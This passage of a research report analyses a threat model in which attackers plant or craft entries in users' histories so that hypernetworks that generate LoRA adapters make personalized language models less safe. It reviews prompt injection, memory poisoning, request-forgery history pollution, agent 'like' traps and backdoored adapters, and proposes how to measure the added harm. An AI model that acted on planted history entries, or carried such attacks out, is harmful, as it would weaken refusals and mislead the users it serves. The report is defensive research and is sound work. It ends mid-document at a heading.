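# Crafted user histories as a way to make personalized AI models unsafe

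## How personalization turns a user's history into model parameters

A personalized language model answers the same request differently for different people by drawing on each user's history, the stored record of their past messages, documents, ratings and other actions. These systems usually start from a shared base model, but they differ in how they use the history. Some add it to the prompt. Others train a small set of extra parameters on it for each user. A newer group feeds it to a second neural network, which outputs those parameters directly.

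In that last design, the add-on becomes part of the model, so anyone who can write entries into the history has some influence over the parameters that determine how the model behaves. These parameters also affect whether the model still refuses to help with, say, building a weapon.

### Prompts and per-user adapters

The simplest way to personalize a model is to put the user's history in the prompt. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions of this. The system can include the whole history or a random sample of it as examples, retrieve only the entries that best match the current request, or add a profile, which is a plain-language summary of the user that a model writes from the history. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same for every user, so removing the text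 removes the personalization. However, the model has to process the extra text with every request, and irrelevant entries make its responses worse.

The alternative is to fine-tune, that is, to continue training the model on one user's data. Doing this to a whole model for each user would be absurdly expensive, so developers train an adapter instead. The usual kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices that multiply whatever passes through them. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x now produces

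h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The number r is the rank, which the developer keeps small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 32,768 numbers each, so the adapter needs 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Llama-2-7B, an open model common in this research, has 32 layers. Adapting two matrices in each layer at rank 8 takes 4.19 million numbers, which is the size that *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) gives for one user's private adapter. The adapter fits in about 8 megabytes.

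A small adapter can still make large changes to a model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four model families, including GPT-3, for which a rank-4 adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Adapters are also easy to swap, so a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and attach a different adapter for each user.

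Tan, Zeng and colleagues personalize a model by training a separate adapter for each user. They call the method OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User" (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers LoRA and similar methods). It first adapts the base model to a task with data from other people, then trains a private adapter on the target user's records. If the history consists of pairs, such as a film description and the tag the user gave it, the adapter learns to predict the second item from the first. If it is only text, the adapter learns to predict the next word. OPPU did better than prompt-based methods on seven tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization, and did best when the prompt also contained retrieved entries or a profile. The test users were the 100 with the longest histories, which favours a method that trains on history.

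OPPU's drawback is that it requires a training job for every user, and retraining as the user's habits change.

### Generating the parameters instead

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the parameters of another network. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (Chauhan et al., 2024) writes this as Θ = H(C; Φ), where the hypernetwork H, with its own weights Φ, takes a context C and returns the weights Θ of the target network. Training updates only Φ, by backpropagating the target network's prediction error through Θ into the hypernetwork. In personalization, C is the user's history or profile, and Θ is usually a LoRA adapter, since generating billions of weights at once would be impractical.

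Once a hypernetwork is trained, adapting to a new user takes a single forward pass, with no further optimization. This is called amortized adaptation, because the developer does the heavy computation once and all later users share the benefit. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Google for phones, and compares it with two alternatives. Prompting takes little setup but slows every request, and per-user training takes a lot of the device's resources, whereas a hypernetwork moves that work into a single training phase done elsewhere. The same approach works for material other than user histories. Doc-to-LoRA, for example, turns documents into adapters, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the generation of weights as a research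 area of its own.

Adapters are not the only thing a network could generate. A language model represents its input, at every layer and for every token (a word or piece of a word), as a long list of numbers called an activation. Activation steering changes behaviour by adding something to that list while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in the space of activations, and α is the steering strength. Steering leaves the base model's weights unchanged. A common way to compute v, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), is to run the model on pairs of prompts, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing its opposite, and average the differences between their activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds αv at one middle layer for every token, and the sign of α determines whether the model moves towards the behaviour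 or away from it. In other versions, such as *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), α can differ by layer and by token. Some personalization systems set v or α from a user's history. In this report, a generator is any trained network that maps a history or profile to LoRA weights, steering vectors or steering strengths, and a generated variant is the base model together with one user's generated parameters.

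### What a generated variant could lose

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and personalization later modifies the same weights that this training adjusts. The simplest form of refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning in which some examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, citing earlier experiments, that training data containing only about 5 percent refusals can produce safe responses to roughly 95 percent of harmful prompts.

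Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI used to train its models to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This failed when a harmful request looked innocent. For GPT-5, the company switched to "safe-completions" training, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then rewards the product, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is. Models trained this way can give partial, high-level answers, and they still refuse when no safe answer exists.

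Neither approach keeps safety behaviour separate and protected from the changes it makes. An adapter adds to the weights that produce refusals, and a steering vector shifts the activations those weights compute. Neither formula restricts these changes to taste and style. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. None produced refusal that was spread across many components of the network, left general capability intact and could still be corrected with small edits.

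### Profile-to-PEFT, step by step

Profile-to-PEFT, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, is the clearest example of a generator that works from user histories. The team, which includes several people who had worked on OPPU, built Profile-to-PEFT to avoid running a training job for each user. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model.

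When a user sends a request, the system first gets a text description of the user. The base model writes a summary of the user's history, and a retriever adds the past entries most relevant to the request, two by default. If the data already include a written profile, the system uses it unchanged.

The instructions for the summary call for behavioural tendencies and rule out specific examples of content, but some of a user's exact words still reach the later stages. The summary that Tan, Zhang and colleagues print for one Twitter user quotes that user's slang, and the retrieved entries are included verbatim in any case.

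An encoder, a separate model whose weights stay fixed, then converts the text into a single vector. The system attaches two learned labels to this vector, one for the layer of the base model and one for the matrix within that layer. The combined vector goes into the hypernetwork, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which outputs a row of numbers that the system splits and reshapes into A and B. The system generates the adapters for all the chosen matrices in one batch. They have rank 8 and attach to the query and value matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. Because the retrieved entries depend on the request, the same user can get slightly different adapter weights from one question to the next.

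Training works on many users at once. For each of them the developers split the history at some time t, generate an adapter from what came before, and check how well the adapted model predicts what the user did afterwards. In symbols, they look for the hypernetwork weights θ that minimize

E_u [ Loss( Ψ ⊕ Gen_θ(p_u), F_u ) ],

where E_u is the average over training users, Ψ is the fixed base model, p_u the profile text from before t, Gen_θ(p_u) the generated adapter, ⊕ the act of attaching it, and F_u the user's later records. The loss is the standard one for fine-tuning, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct text. So the hypernetwork learns which weights tend to suit which descriptions, and it can apply this to people who were not in the training set.

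### How well it works

Tan, Zhang and colleagues compared their system with OPPU and with several prompt-based methods on ten tasks from LaMP and its long-text counterpart LongLaMP. The averages are for randomly chosen test users who were not in the hypernetwork's training data. ROUGE-L measures how much the generated text overlaps with what the user wrote.

| Method | Classification accuracy | ROUGE-L | Time to make one user's parameters | Time per request |
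|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no personalization | 0.505 | 0.207 | none | 32 ms |
| Summary and retrieved entries in the prompt | 0.565 | 0.214 | none | 67 ms |
| Whole history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.224 | none | 462 ms |
| OPPU with LoRA | 0.568 | 0.221 | 20.44 s | 36 ms |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.580 | 0.244 | 0.57 s | 40 ms |

Profile-to-PEFT and OPPU each did better on five of the ten tasks, which is not apparent from the averages. OPPU's five included news categorization and predicting product ratings. On a harder test, with users chosen to be as unlike the training population as possible, Profile-to-PEFT did better on seven.

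An independent rerun by Sui and colleagues was less favorable to generated adapters. They ran the released code of both systems on Llama-2-7B and found OPPU ahead on five of six LaMP tasks, mostly by small margins, though on film tagging it scored 0.619 against 0.521. Their test users were again those with the longest histories, which may account for some of the difference, although Tan, Zhang and colleagues had found their system competitive with OPPU at every history length they tried. Overall, generated adapters seem to come close to trained ones and sometimes beat them.

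Profile-to-PEFT has a much clearer advantage in speed. It was 33 times faster than the fastest variant of OPPU, which trains a soft prompt instead of a LoRA adapter and needed 18.78 seconds per user. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours on eight A100 processors, but the time saved per user makes up for this after about 1,450 users.

The hypernetwork seems to benefit more from varied training users than from a larger number of them. Its performance barely changed when Tan, Zhang and colleagues increased the training users from 20 to 100 percent of the available population. When they drew the training users from 50 clusters of similar profiles instead of 10, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality) on the dissimilar test users rose from about 0.508 to 0.560.

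The other finding is that the profile's summary contributes more to accuracy than its retrieved entries do. On the same dissimilar users, accuracy was 0.562 with the summary alone, 0.538 with the retrieved entries alone, and 0.581 with the full profile. Shuffling the profiles lowered accuracy to 0.535, about the level of the base model, so the adapter evidently depends on what the profile contains. That dependence may be weaker than the shuffling result suggests, because in a separate test a random user's profile lowered accuracy only to 0.570. Part of the gain probably comes from adapting to the task, regardless of the user.

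### What nobody measured

All of these figures measure usefulness. Tan, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, rating error and text overlap, and had GPT-4o grade some answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user. They did not give the generated variants harmful requests or compare refusals before and after attaching an adapter. Their training objective also has no safety term. It trains an adapter to predict what the user did next, so it would penalize a loss of refusals only if that loss made the predictions worse. None of this shows that Profile-to-PEFT weakens refusal. The base model had its own safety training, and adapters for tagging films may well leave that training intact.

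In their ethics section, they warn that "a crafted profile" could generate parameters that make the model subtly persuade or mislead a user, and they call for methods to audit both the input data and the resulting models. Sui and colleagues also mention manipulation of user data as a risk of history-based personalization, but neither group tested this risk. In a survey of the wider field, Han and colleagues list the robustness and safety of operations on weights among the open questions.

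These systems are still research prototypes. Tan, Zhang and colleagues published Profile-to-PEFT at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with experiments on public datasets. Augenstein and colleagues also used public data and leave readiness for production to future work. Sui and colleagues report only benchmark results for their proposed system, LINEUP. None of the three groups reports a deployment to real users. But Tan, Zhang and colleagues have released their code, the base model is free to download, and the method would save a noticeable amount of time for a company with millions of users.

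A company that used a generator to produce model weights from user histories would be linking histories and weights that used to be separate. A user's history comes from many sources, some of which the user may not control, and nobody vets it the way a laboratory vets training data. This raises the question of how much someone who writes part of that history could change the model.

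## What the attack is, who can carry it out and how success is measured

The attacker writes entries into a user's history so that the generator outputs parameters that make the model less safe. The resulting model might then comply with harmful requests that the base model refuses, or give one particular user bad advice. The attacker supplies only text or actions of the kind the service already collects, and never edits the weights.

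The case for concern rests on five premises:

1. An attacker can write part of the history.
2. Changes in the history change the generated parameters.
3. The parameters that a history can produce include unsafe ones.
4. The attacker can find a history that produces them.
5. The resulting harm is greater than the same text would cause in a prompt, or it escapes checks that a prompt would face.

Any of these could be false, in which case the attack would either fail or add nothing to the problems that prompts already cause. A generator might be able to produce unsafe parameters, but an attacker might have no practical way to find the history that leads to them. A generator might also react too weakly to its input for any history to matter much. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents another system that generates adapters from histories, reports a cosine similarity of 0.998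 between the adapters that Profile-to-PEFT made for different users, where 1 means that the adapters point in the same direction. The figure for the WASP system was 0.572.

Whether outsiders can write to a user's history depends largely on ordinary web security, and researchers have studied this question for more than a decade.

### Three possible attackers

The simplest attacker is a user who writes a strange history for their own account, which doesn't require breaking into anything. The user can add as many entries as the service accepts, test the resulting variant and start again if it still refuses. This user wants help with something harmful, so the people at risk are third parties.

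An outsider adds crafted content to another user's history. They usually control only a small part of that history and may never see what the victim's variant does. Weakening the variant's refusals would also help them little, because a victim who never asks for anything harmful would get the same answers as before. An outsider gains more from a variant that recommends their product, writes insecure code or readily follows instructions hidden in a web page.

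Both of these attackers tamper with what a finished generator reads, which is called test-time poisoning. A participant in the generator's training could instead supply data or updates that change how it responds to everyone's history, which is called training-time poisoning. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), most attacks that use model updates were designed for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own devices and send updates to a server that combines them. Most backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) added this way fade if the attacker stops taking part regularly. An attacker who takes part in training could choose a history and train the generator to produce unsafe parameters from it, instead of searching for a history that already produces them.

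Research on recommender systems makes a similar distinction. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) uses "data poisoning" for adding fake users to the training data and "profile pollution" for altering a real user's history. The two can overlap when a system keeps learning from its users. The attack in *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) replaces a small number of items in real users' histories, and the recommender then trains on the altered histories. The real incidents that NIST lists also involved continual learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, lasted less than a day in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the Gmail spam filter. If a company regularly retrained its generator on recent histories, an outsider's planted entries could affect the victim's variant first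 and other people's later.

### How it differs from related attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. It has to be in the model's input at the time of the request, whereas a crafted history acts through the model's weights and can be absent by then. The two overlap if a service stores a user's jailbreak attempts and later generates an adapter from them. Any lasting drop in refusals would then come from the adapter, even if the user never intended it.

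In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email, and the model follows them as though the user had written them. A crafted history doesn't need to contain instructions, because bland posts would be enough if the generator happened to map them to bad parameters. Profile-to-PEFT allows a mixed case, because the base model summarizes the history before the generator gets it. An entry could contain an instruction for the summarizer, which would make the attack a prompt injection at that step and an attack on the parameters afterwards.

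The most similar attack is memory poisoning, which Microsoft (2026) defines as an outside party putting unauthorized instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, so that the assistant treats them as the user's own preferences. Attackers often do this through prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to remember that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. It also says that such memories could be planted through files in cloud storage, uploaded images or web pages. Assistants of this kind put the stored text back into later prompts, while a generator would turn it into parameters. A service could well do both with the same stored memories, and it would then take an experiment to find out how much of the damage each caused.

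Malicious shared adapters are a different problem, although the end product looks the same. Public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in one. In that case the attacker controls how the adapter is made, and the victim has to download it. With a generator, the service's own software makes the adapter, and the attacker controls only some of the input. Someone who crafted a history, saved the resulting adapter and uploaded it to a hub would be combining the two attacks.

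### Writing to another person's history

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that any website could write to its visitors' histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon. The attack used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site. If the visitor is logged in there, the request looks like their own. A page could therefore make it seem that a visitor had watched certain videos or searched for certain terms, and the visitor would see nothing unusual.

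The attacker first worked out roughly how the service used histories, from published descriptions or by experiment. They then chose "seed" entries likely to push a target item up the victim's recommendations, and finally injected those entries into the victim's history. On YouTube, the seeds were videos that people tended to watch together with the target.

| Service and test | Result |
|---|---|
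| YouTube, new accounts | Promoted videos from all 100 channels tried |
| YouTube, volunteers' own accounts | Worked on 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Google, short-term, pages already among the top ten results | 371 of 846 moved up (44%) |
| Google, short-term, pages on the second or third screen of results | 358 of 1,290 reached the first (28%) |
| Google, long-term, pages already among the top ten results | 851 of 4,959 moved up (17%) |
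| Google, long-term, pages on the second or third screen of results | 80 of 11,020 reached the first (under 1%) |
| Amazon, best-selling products | About 78% appeared among the recommendations |

Google adjusted results to a user's last few searches and, separately, to their whole search record, and each kind of attack exploited one of these. The short-term attack needed only one to three search terms but wore off after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. The long-term attack used 25 terms, and Xing and colleagues counted it as a success only if the page was still higher after 20 unrelated searches. The 17 percent figure is generous, since they tried 25 random sets of terms for each page and kept the best. Of 100 successful long-term attacks, 72 still worked after 60 further searches.

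A long genuine history gave a little protection. Among the ten YouTube volunteers who shared their records, those who had watched more videos were generally harder to influence, but the attack still succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time on one account with almost 3,500 views. When the team repeated its successful Google attacks on ten volunteers' accounts, 97 percent of the short-term attacks and 78 percent of the long-term attacks still worked.

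The following year, several of the same researchers applied the idea to advertising. *Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) describes how a dishonest website can load other pages in invisible frames so that an advertising exchange records the visitor as interested in, say, health insurance. Advertisers then pay the website more to reach that visitor. The team tested this on DoubleClick, one of the largest exchanges, by replaying the browsing records of 619 real users. The attack influenced up to 74 percent of the ads shown through re-marketing, which targets people who have visited one specific advertiser's page. It influenced at most 12 percent of the ads shown through behavioural targeting, which infers general interests from the pages someone visits. The website's revenue rose by as much as 33 percent on average.

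In both studies, planted entries worked best when a few actions determined the outcome, and less well when the service used a longer record. Generators may well show the same pattern. If so, a generator that reads two retrieved entries would be easier to steer than one that reads a summary of several years, provided the attacker could get an entry retrieved. This is only an analogy, because none of the services in these studies generated weights for a language model.

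These exploits are old, and Xing and colleagues called them fragile. A site can stop forged requests by requiring each one to include a secret token that only its own pages contain. But an AI assistant seems to have had the same weakness. LayerX, a browser-security company, reported in October 2025 that a malicious page could use request forgery to write hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory, which would then apply on every device where the victim used the account. LayerX sells protection against such attacks and withheld the technical details, so its report is weaker evidence than the 2013 experiments. LayerX also gives no success rate and acknowledges that ChatGPT blocked some attempts or displayed a mild warning.

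Companies are already trying to write to assistants' memories for commercial reasons. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that people received by email. The links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button, open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were legitimate businesses, and anyone can download a tool that makes the buttons. Microsoft counted attempts, and how often they worked varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own Copilot.

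An outsider may not need to forge anything if the victim has an AI agent that acts for them. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studied agents that run a person's social media account. The attacker knows the user's public biography and publishes a single batch of posts. The agent then likes some of these posts on its own, so every entry in the history is genuine.

The attack exploits the way the simulated platform ranks posts:

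score = (similarity of post to user) × (1 + average similarity of post to recent likes).

Some of the attacker's posts closely match the user's biography, and the rest move away from it in four further stages. Each like raises the scores of similar posts, including those slightly further from the user's interests, but this drift has a limit. Suppose the recent likes are all near-copies of a planted post whose similarity to the user is s. That post scores about 2s, while an ordinary post with similarity c that barely makes the candidate list scores about c(1 + cs). The planted post stays on the list only if s is at least c/(2 − c²), so if c is 0.8, s can fall to about 0.59.

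Xing, He and Li ran this attack for 400 rounds with 50 simulated users and six language models as the agent. Posts from the final stage filled half of the ten-post feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. Because of the likes, 48 to 68 of the 200 planted posts became candidates despite resembling the user too little to qualify otherwise, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of those. Planted posts also made up a large part of the feed when the researchers used OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

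The simulation was fairly easy for the attacker, because it left out the age and popularity of posts and about one post in eleven was the attacker's. Agents told to prefer variety liked far fewer of the planted posts. The posts weren't harmful, so the experiment shows that an attacker can control a history, but not that this causes damage. Still, the token defence wouldn't help here, because the victim's own agent liked the posts.

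What an agent reads in the background can have a similar effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, placed misinformation on a replica of a social network that OpenClaw agents check while their users are away. The posts contained no instructions to the agents. Agents saved the false claims to long-term memory up to 91 percent of the time, and the claims affected up to 76 percent of later sessions. The researchers tested only one version of OpenClaw, from January 2026, and developers have since proposed a partial fix.

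Premise 1 is therefore true of users who attack their own variants, and outsiders have done the same on services that record views, searches, likes or memories. How far this extends to generators depends on what data a company gives them. The histories that Tan and colleagues used consist mostly of things people wrote or rated themselves, such as tweets and product reviews. An outsider could add to those only by posting from the victim's account. Adding to a history would be much easier if it also included emails the user had received, pages their agent had read or posts the agent had liked.

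### Why not just use a jailbreak?

One objection is that a user who can already jailbreak a model gains nothing by attacking their own adapter, because crafting a history takes more work than writing a prompt and produces the same forbidden answer. If the base model is free to download, the user can also skip the generator and fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

For this attacker, the objection is mostly right. Crafting one history and then making plain requests for weeks would save some effort, but pasting a jailbreak into each conversation isn't hard either. The more important difference is that later prompts would contain no jailbreak text. A company that screens prompts for known jailbreaks would find only a direct question, though it could still block the question or the answer. It could also screen histories before the generator reads them, so the attacker would have to get past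 that filter instead. Screening histories is harder if they never leave the user's phone, which Xie and colleagues present as an advantage of generating adapters on the device.

The objection doesn't apply when the attack targets someone else, because an outsider normally can't type a jailbreak into the victim's prompt. The outsider could instead poison an assistant's memory, which also persists, but users can read saved memories. Microsoft advises them to review these and delete any they don't recognize. A user would learn nothing from looking at the millions of numbers in an adapter.

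Deleting the planted entry might not undo its effect either. Profile-to-PEFT builds its adapter from the current history, so the entry's influence should disappear once the system makes a new summary and adapter. WASP instead keeps a numerical state for each user, about 8.7 megabytes including the adapter, and updates it with each new batch of interactions without rereading the old ones. In a partly synthetic test on film preferences, Xie and colleagues found that WASP still acted on 99.7 percent of the preferences that a later update didn't mention and adopted every preference that the update revised. A planted preference could presumably survive updates in the same way if nothing in the user's later behaviour contradicted it. The service would have to rebuild the state from a cleaned history to be certain of removing it.

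The strongest reason to worry about generators is that an outsider could cause a lasting change that the victim can't see. Users who make their own variant unsafe are a concern mainly if the adapter allows something that prompts can't achieve, or that the company would have caught in a prompt.

### Measuring what the adapter adds

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. A high rate for a variant made from a crafted history doesn't show that the generator caused it, since the same text might have worked as well in a prompt. Personalization might also weaken refusals even when the history is ordinary. To separate these effects, researchers need to measure the rate in four conditions, with an ordinary history and a crafted one each tested in the prompt and as an adapter. In the adapter conditions, the history must stay out of the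 prompt.

The rates in this example are invented.

| | History in the prompt | History as an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary history | 6% | 8% |
| Crafted history | 20% | 35% |
| Added by the crafted history | 14 points | 27 points |

The crafted history adds 14 percentage points in the prompt and 27 as an adapter, so the parameter route contributes 13 points to the attack. Simpler comparisons would overstate this contribution. Subtracting 6 from 35 gives 29 points, but that includes 14 from text that also works in a prompt and 2 from using an adapter at all. Comparing only the two crafted histories gives 15 points, which still includes those 2.

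A difference of 13 points could easily be noise in a small experiment. If each of the four rates came from a separate set of 100 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −1 to 27 points. With 400 requests per rate, it would narrow to between 6 and 20. The experiment should also use many crafted histories, because one that works might be a fluke. And if the crafted prompt already succeeded 95 percent of the time, the adapter could barely raise that rate, so the experiment would need requests on which the prompt doesn't already succeed.

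The two columns have to start from the same model. In their tests of usefulness, Xie and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the tasks without any personal data, then used the result for every method. On their randomly chosen users, average classification accuracy was 62.5 percent with the full history in the prompt and 74.2 percent with an adapter that WASP had generated from the history. The same record can evidently affect accuracy quite differently by the two routes. Augenstein and colleagues also compared the routes, and they included a single adapter trained on everyone's data to show how much of a change comes from fine-tuning in general. A safety test should include the same baseline.

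Using the same crafted history in the prompt and in the generator isolates the effect of the parameters, but an attacker would write a different history for each. A fair estimate of the practical danger would therefore also compare the best history an attacker can find for each route with the same number of attempts.

An outsider's attack should be measured by the share of programs that contain a security hole, or of answers that recommend the attacker's product, when the victim asks ordinary questions, rather than by compliance with harmful requests. The same four conditions would work with these measures. A result of zero extra points wouldn't settle premise 5, because the adapter might do no more harm than the prompt and still get past a filter that would have stopped the prompt. Testing that means running the company's actual checks on both routes and counting the attacks that get through.

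## What a history can make a LoRA generator produce

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on a network that generates LoRA adapters for a language model. New generators came out in October and November 2026, but their developers mostly measure whether an adapter helps the model recall a document, imitate a writer or finish a task. The evidence on premise 2 (that changing the history changes the parameters) and premise 3 (that a history can produce unsafe parameters) therefore comes from experiments done for other purposes and from the generators' designs.

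### A generator whose input controls safety

The closest thing to a direct test is *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), a system meant to make models safer. It trains a hypernetwork to turn written safety policies, such as rules on privacy or misinformation, into an adapter that makes the model follow them. A company could use it to serve customers who need different rules without training a model for every combination. A mask determines which policies the hypernetwork receives.

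The hypernetwork was trained on two kinds of response to each harmful prompt, one that the model gave with the relevant policy in its prompt and one that it gave without the policy. The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that lead to the first kind when the policy is on and the second kind when the mask removes it.

A 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 97.6 percent of the harmful test prompts with every policy on and 90.9 percent with the relevant policy masked, compared with 80.0 percent for the base model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 90.1, 83.9 and 70.8 percent. The masked figures come from a version that had completed only the first of two training stages, so the size of the drop is approximate. Masking the policy made little difference in some categories, such as violence, apparently because the base model's own training still made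 it refuse.

A generator's input can evidently affect how safe the resulting variant is. But Pathmanathan and Huang trained their generator to work this way, and the developer sets the mask, whereas a user history is text that other people may have written. The masked variants were also still safer on average than the base model, and it may well be easier to take away protection that an adapter added than protection the base model already had.

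### Sixteen coefficients per matrix

The system that Augenstein and colleagues built for phones shows how a generator's design limits its output. It reads eight examples of a user's writing, each pairing a request with the user's response, and has two parts. The first, the embedder, is the phone's own language model with a small extra adapter. It turns the examples into a single vector by averaging the vectors for all their tokens. The second part is a bank of small networks, one for each A or B matrix in the adapter being generated. Each network compresses the user's vector to k numbers (16 in all the experiments) and then expands them into a full matrix.

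Because the expansion is linear, every matrix it produces is a weighted sum of fixed matrices:

A = P₀ + c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c₁₆P₁₆.

Training sets the P matrices, which Augenstein and colleagues call "principal" matrices, and they are the same for every user. Only the coefficients c₁ to c₁₆ depend on the history. (The description of the system doesn't mention the offset P₀, but the published parameter counts imply it, since the bank grows by exactly 17 numbers for each number added to the adapter.)

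If A has 4 rows and 1,000 columns, fine-tuning can set each of its 4,000 entries separately, but the generator can set only 16 coefficients. It can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible matrices, whatever the user writes. The coefficients for every matrix in the adapter also come from the same user vector, so the matrices can't vary independently.

However, a small family of adapters can still include unsafe ones. Suppose that P₃, at a high weight, makes the model more compliant, perhaps because it helped to imitate obliging users. A history that produced a large c₃ would then weaken the model's refusals, even though it controlled only 16 numbers per matrix. As with Profile-to-PEFT, the training objective has no safety term to prevent this. It's equally possible that no reachable combination is unsafe. Someone with access to the weights could check by searching over user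 vectors instead of histories. If no vector produced an unsafe adapter, no history could either.

The backdoors in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* show that low rank doesn't offer much protection. But those adapters came from fine-tuning, which isn't limited to the family of adapters a generator has learned to produce, so they don't show that any particular generator can produce an unsafe one.

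### Giving the generator the wrong history

Augenstein and colleagues also checked whether their generator used the histories. They gave each test user a Gemma 3 1B adapter made from a different user's examples, then had the adapted model write Amazon reviews in the test user's style. They scored the reviews with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words each one shares with the user's real review.

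| Adapter | ROUGE-1 at rank 4 | ROUGE-1 at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the user's own history | 34.08 | 34.79 |
| Generated from another user's history | 31.93 | 33.10 |
| One shared adapter, no personalization | 33.06 | 33.41 |

At rank 4, using someone else's history hurt slightly more than using the user's own history helped. Adapters generated from a user's own history beat the shared adapter for 77 percent of users, while adapters generated from someone else's history beat it for 26 percent.

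Premise 2 holds for this system. The history affects the adapter, and an unsuitable history makes the model worse than no personalization. The evidence for Profile-to-PEFT was weaker, since a random user's profile made little difference. But the difference here is a modest two ROUGE points, and the mismatched histories were ordinary reviews that nobody had chosen for their effect.

A crafted history might move the adapter further, or it might just make the generator produce an adapter that works badly. Augenstein and colleagues expect their system to do poorly for an "iconoclastic" user because it relies on new users resembling the people in its training data. A crafted history could be unusual in the same way, but a model that imitates someone's style badly may still refuse harmful requests.

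### Doc-to-LoRA, and adapters that carry instructions

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) designed a generator for documents, but they mention personalization and chat history as future uses. The frozen base model reads the text, producing activations for every token at every layer. A Perceiver, a network in which a fixed number of learned queries attend to an input of any length, then condenses each layer's activations into r vectors, where r is the rank of the adapter. A final stage turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B. The adapter is therefore the same size for short and long texts, at least until a text is long enough to need splitting.

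The training objective is to imitate the base model as it behaves with the text in its prompt. Let p(y | x, c) be the probability that the base model gives response y to question x when text c is in the prompt. Let q_c(y | x) be the probability that it gives the same response with the adapter generated from c and no text in the prompt. Training minimizes the average of

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ q_c(y | x) )

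over many texts and questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and it is zero when they are identical. The training set had about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages, and another model wrote ten questions about each web page.

On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the adapted model reached about 82 percent of the base model's score with the passage in its prompt. Making the adapter took less than a second.

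Charakorn and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to an attack. They reversed the roles by giving the question to the generator and putting the passage in the prompt, so the model could get the question only from its adapter. Its answers contained 58.7 percent of the expected words, compared with 18.5 percent when the base model had the question but no passage. The answers were very wordy, and the generator had never trained on this arrangement. Still, a generator built to store facts had encoded a request in an adapter. An instruction planted in a history might also work as an instruction after the generator turns it into weights.

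Other researchers have trained generators specifically to change behaviour. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to improve an AI agent. After each failed attempt at a task, a supervising model writes feedback, and the generator turns it into an adapter for the next attempt. The paper compared this method with Reflexion, which puts written feedback in the prompt. The adapter method's success rate was 13.9 percent higher on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 18.2 percent higher on a simulated shopping site. Wen and colleagues say that agents often fail to follow feedback in their prompts, and that putting it in the weights changes their behaviour more reliably.

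If the same is true of malicious text, a crafted history could do more harm as an adapter than in a prompt (premise 5). However, this generator had been trained on successful attempts at similar tasks. It would have no such training for a history meant to produce unsafe behaviour, unless the attacker had also tampered with the generator.

### How much one planted entry counts

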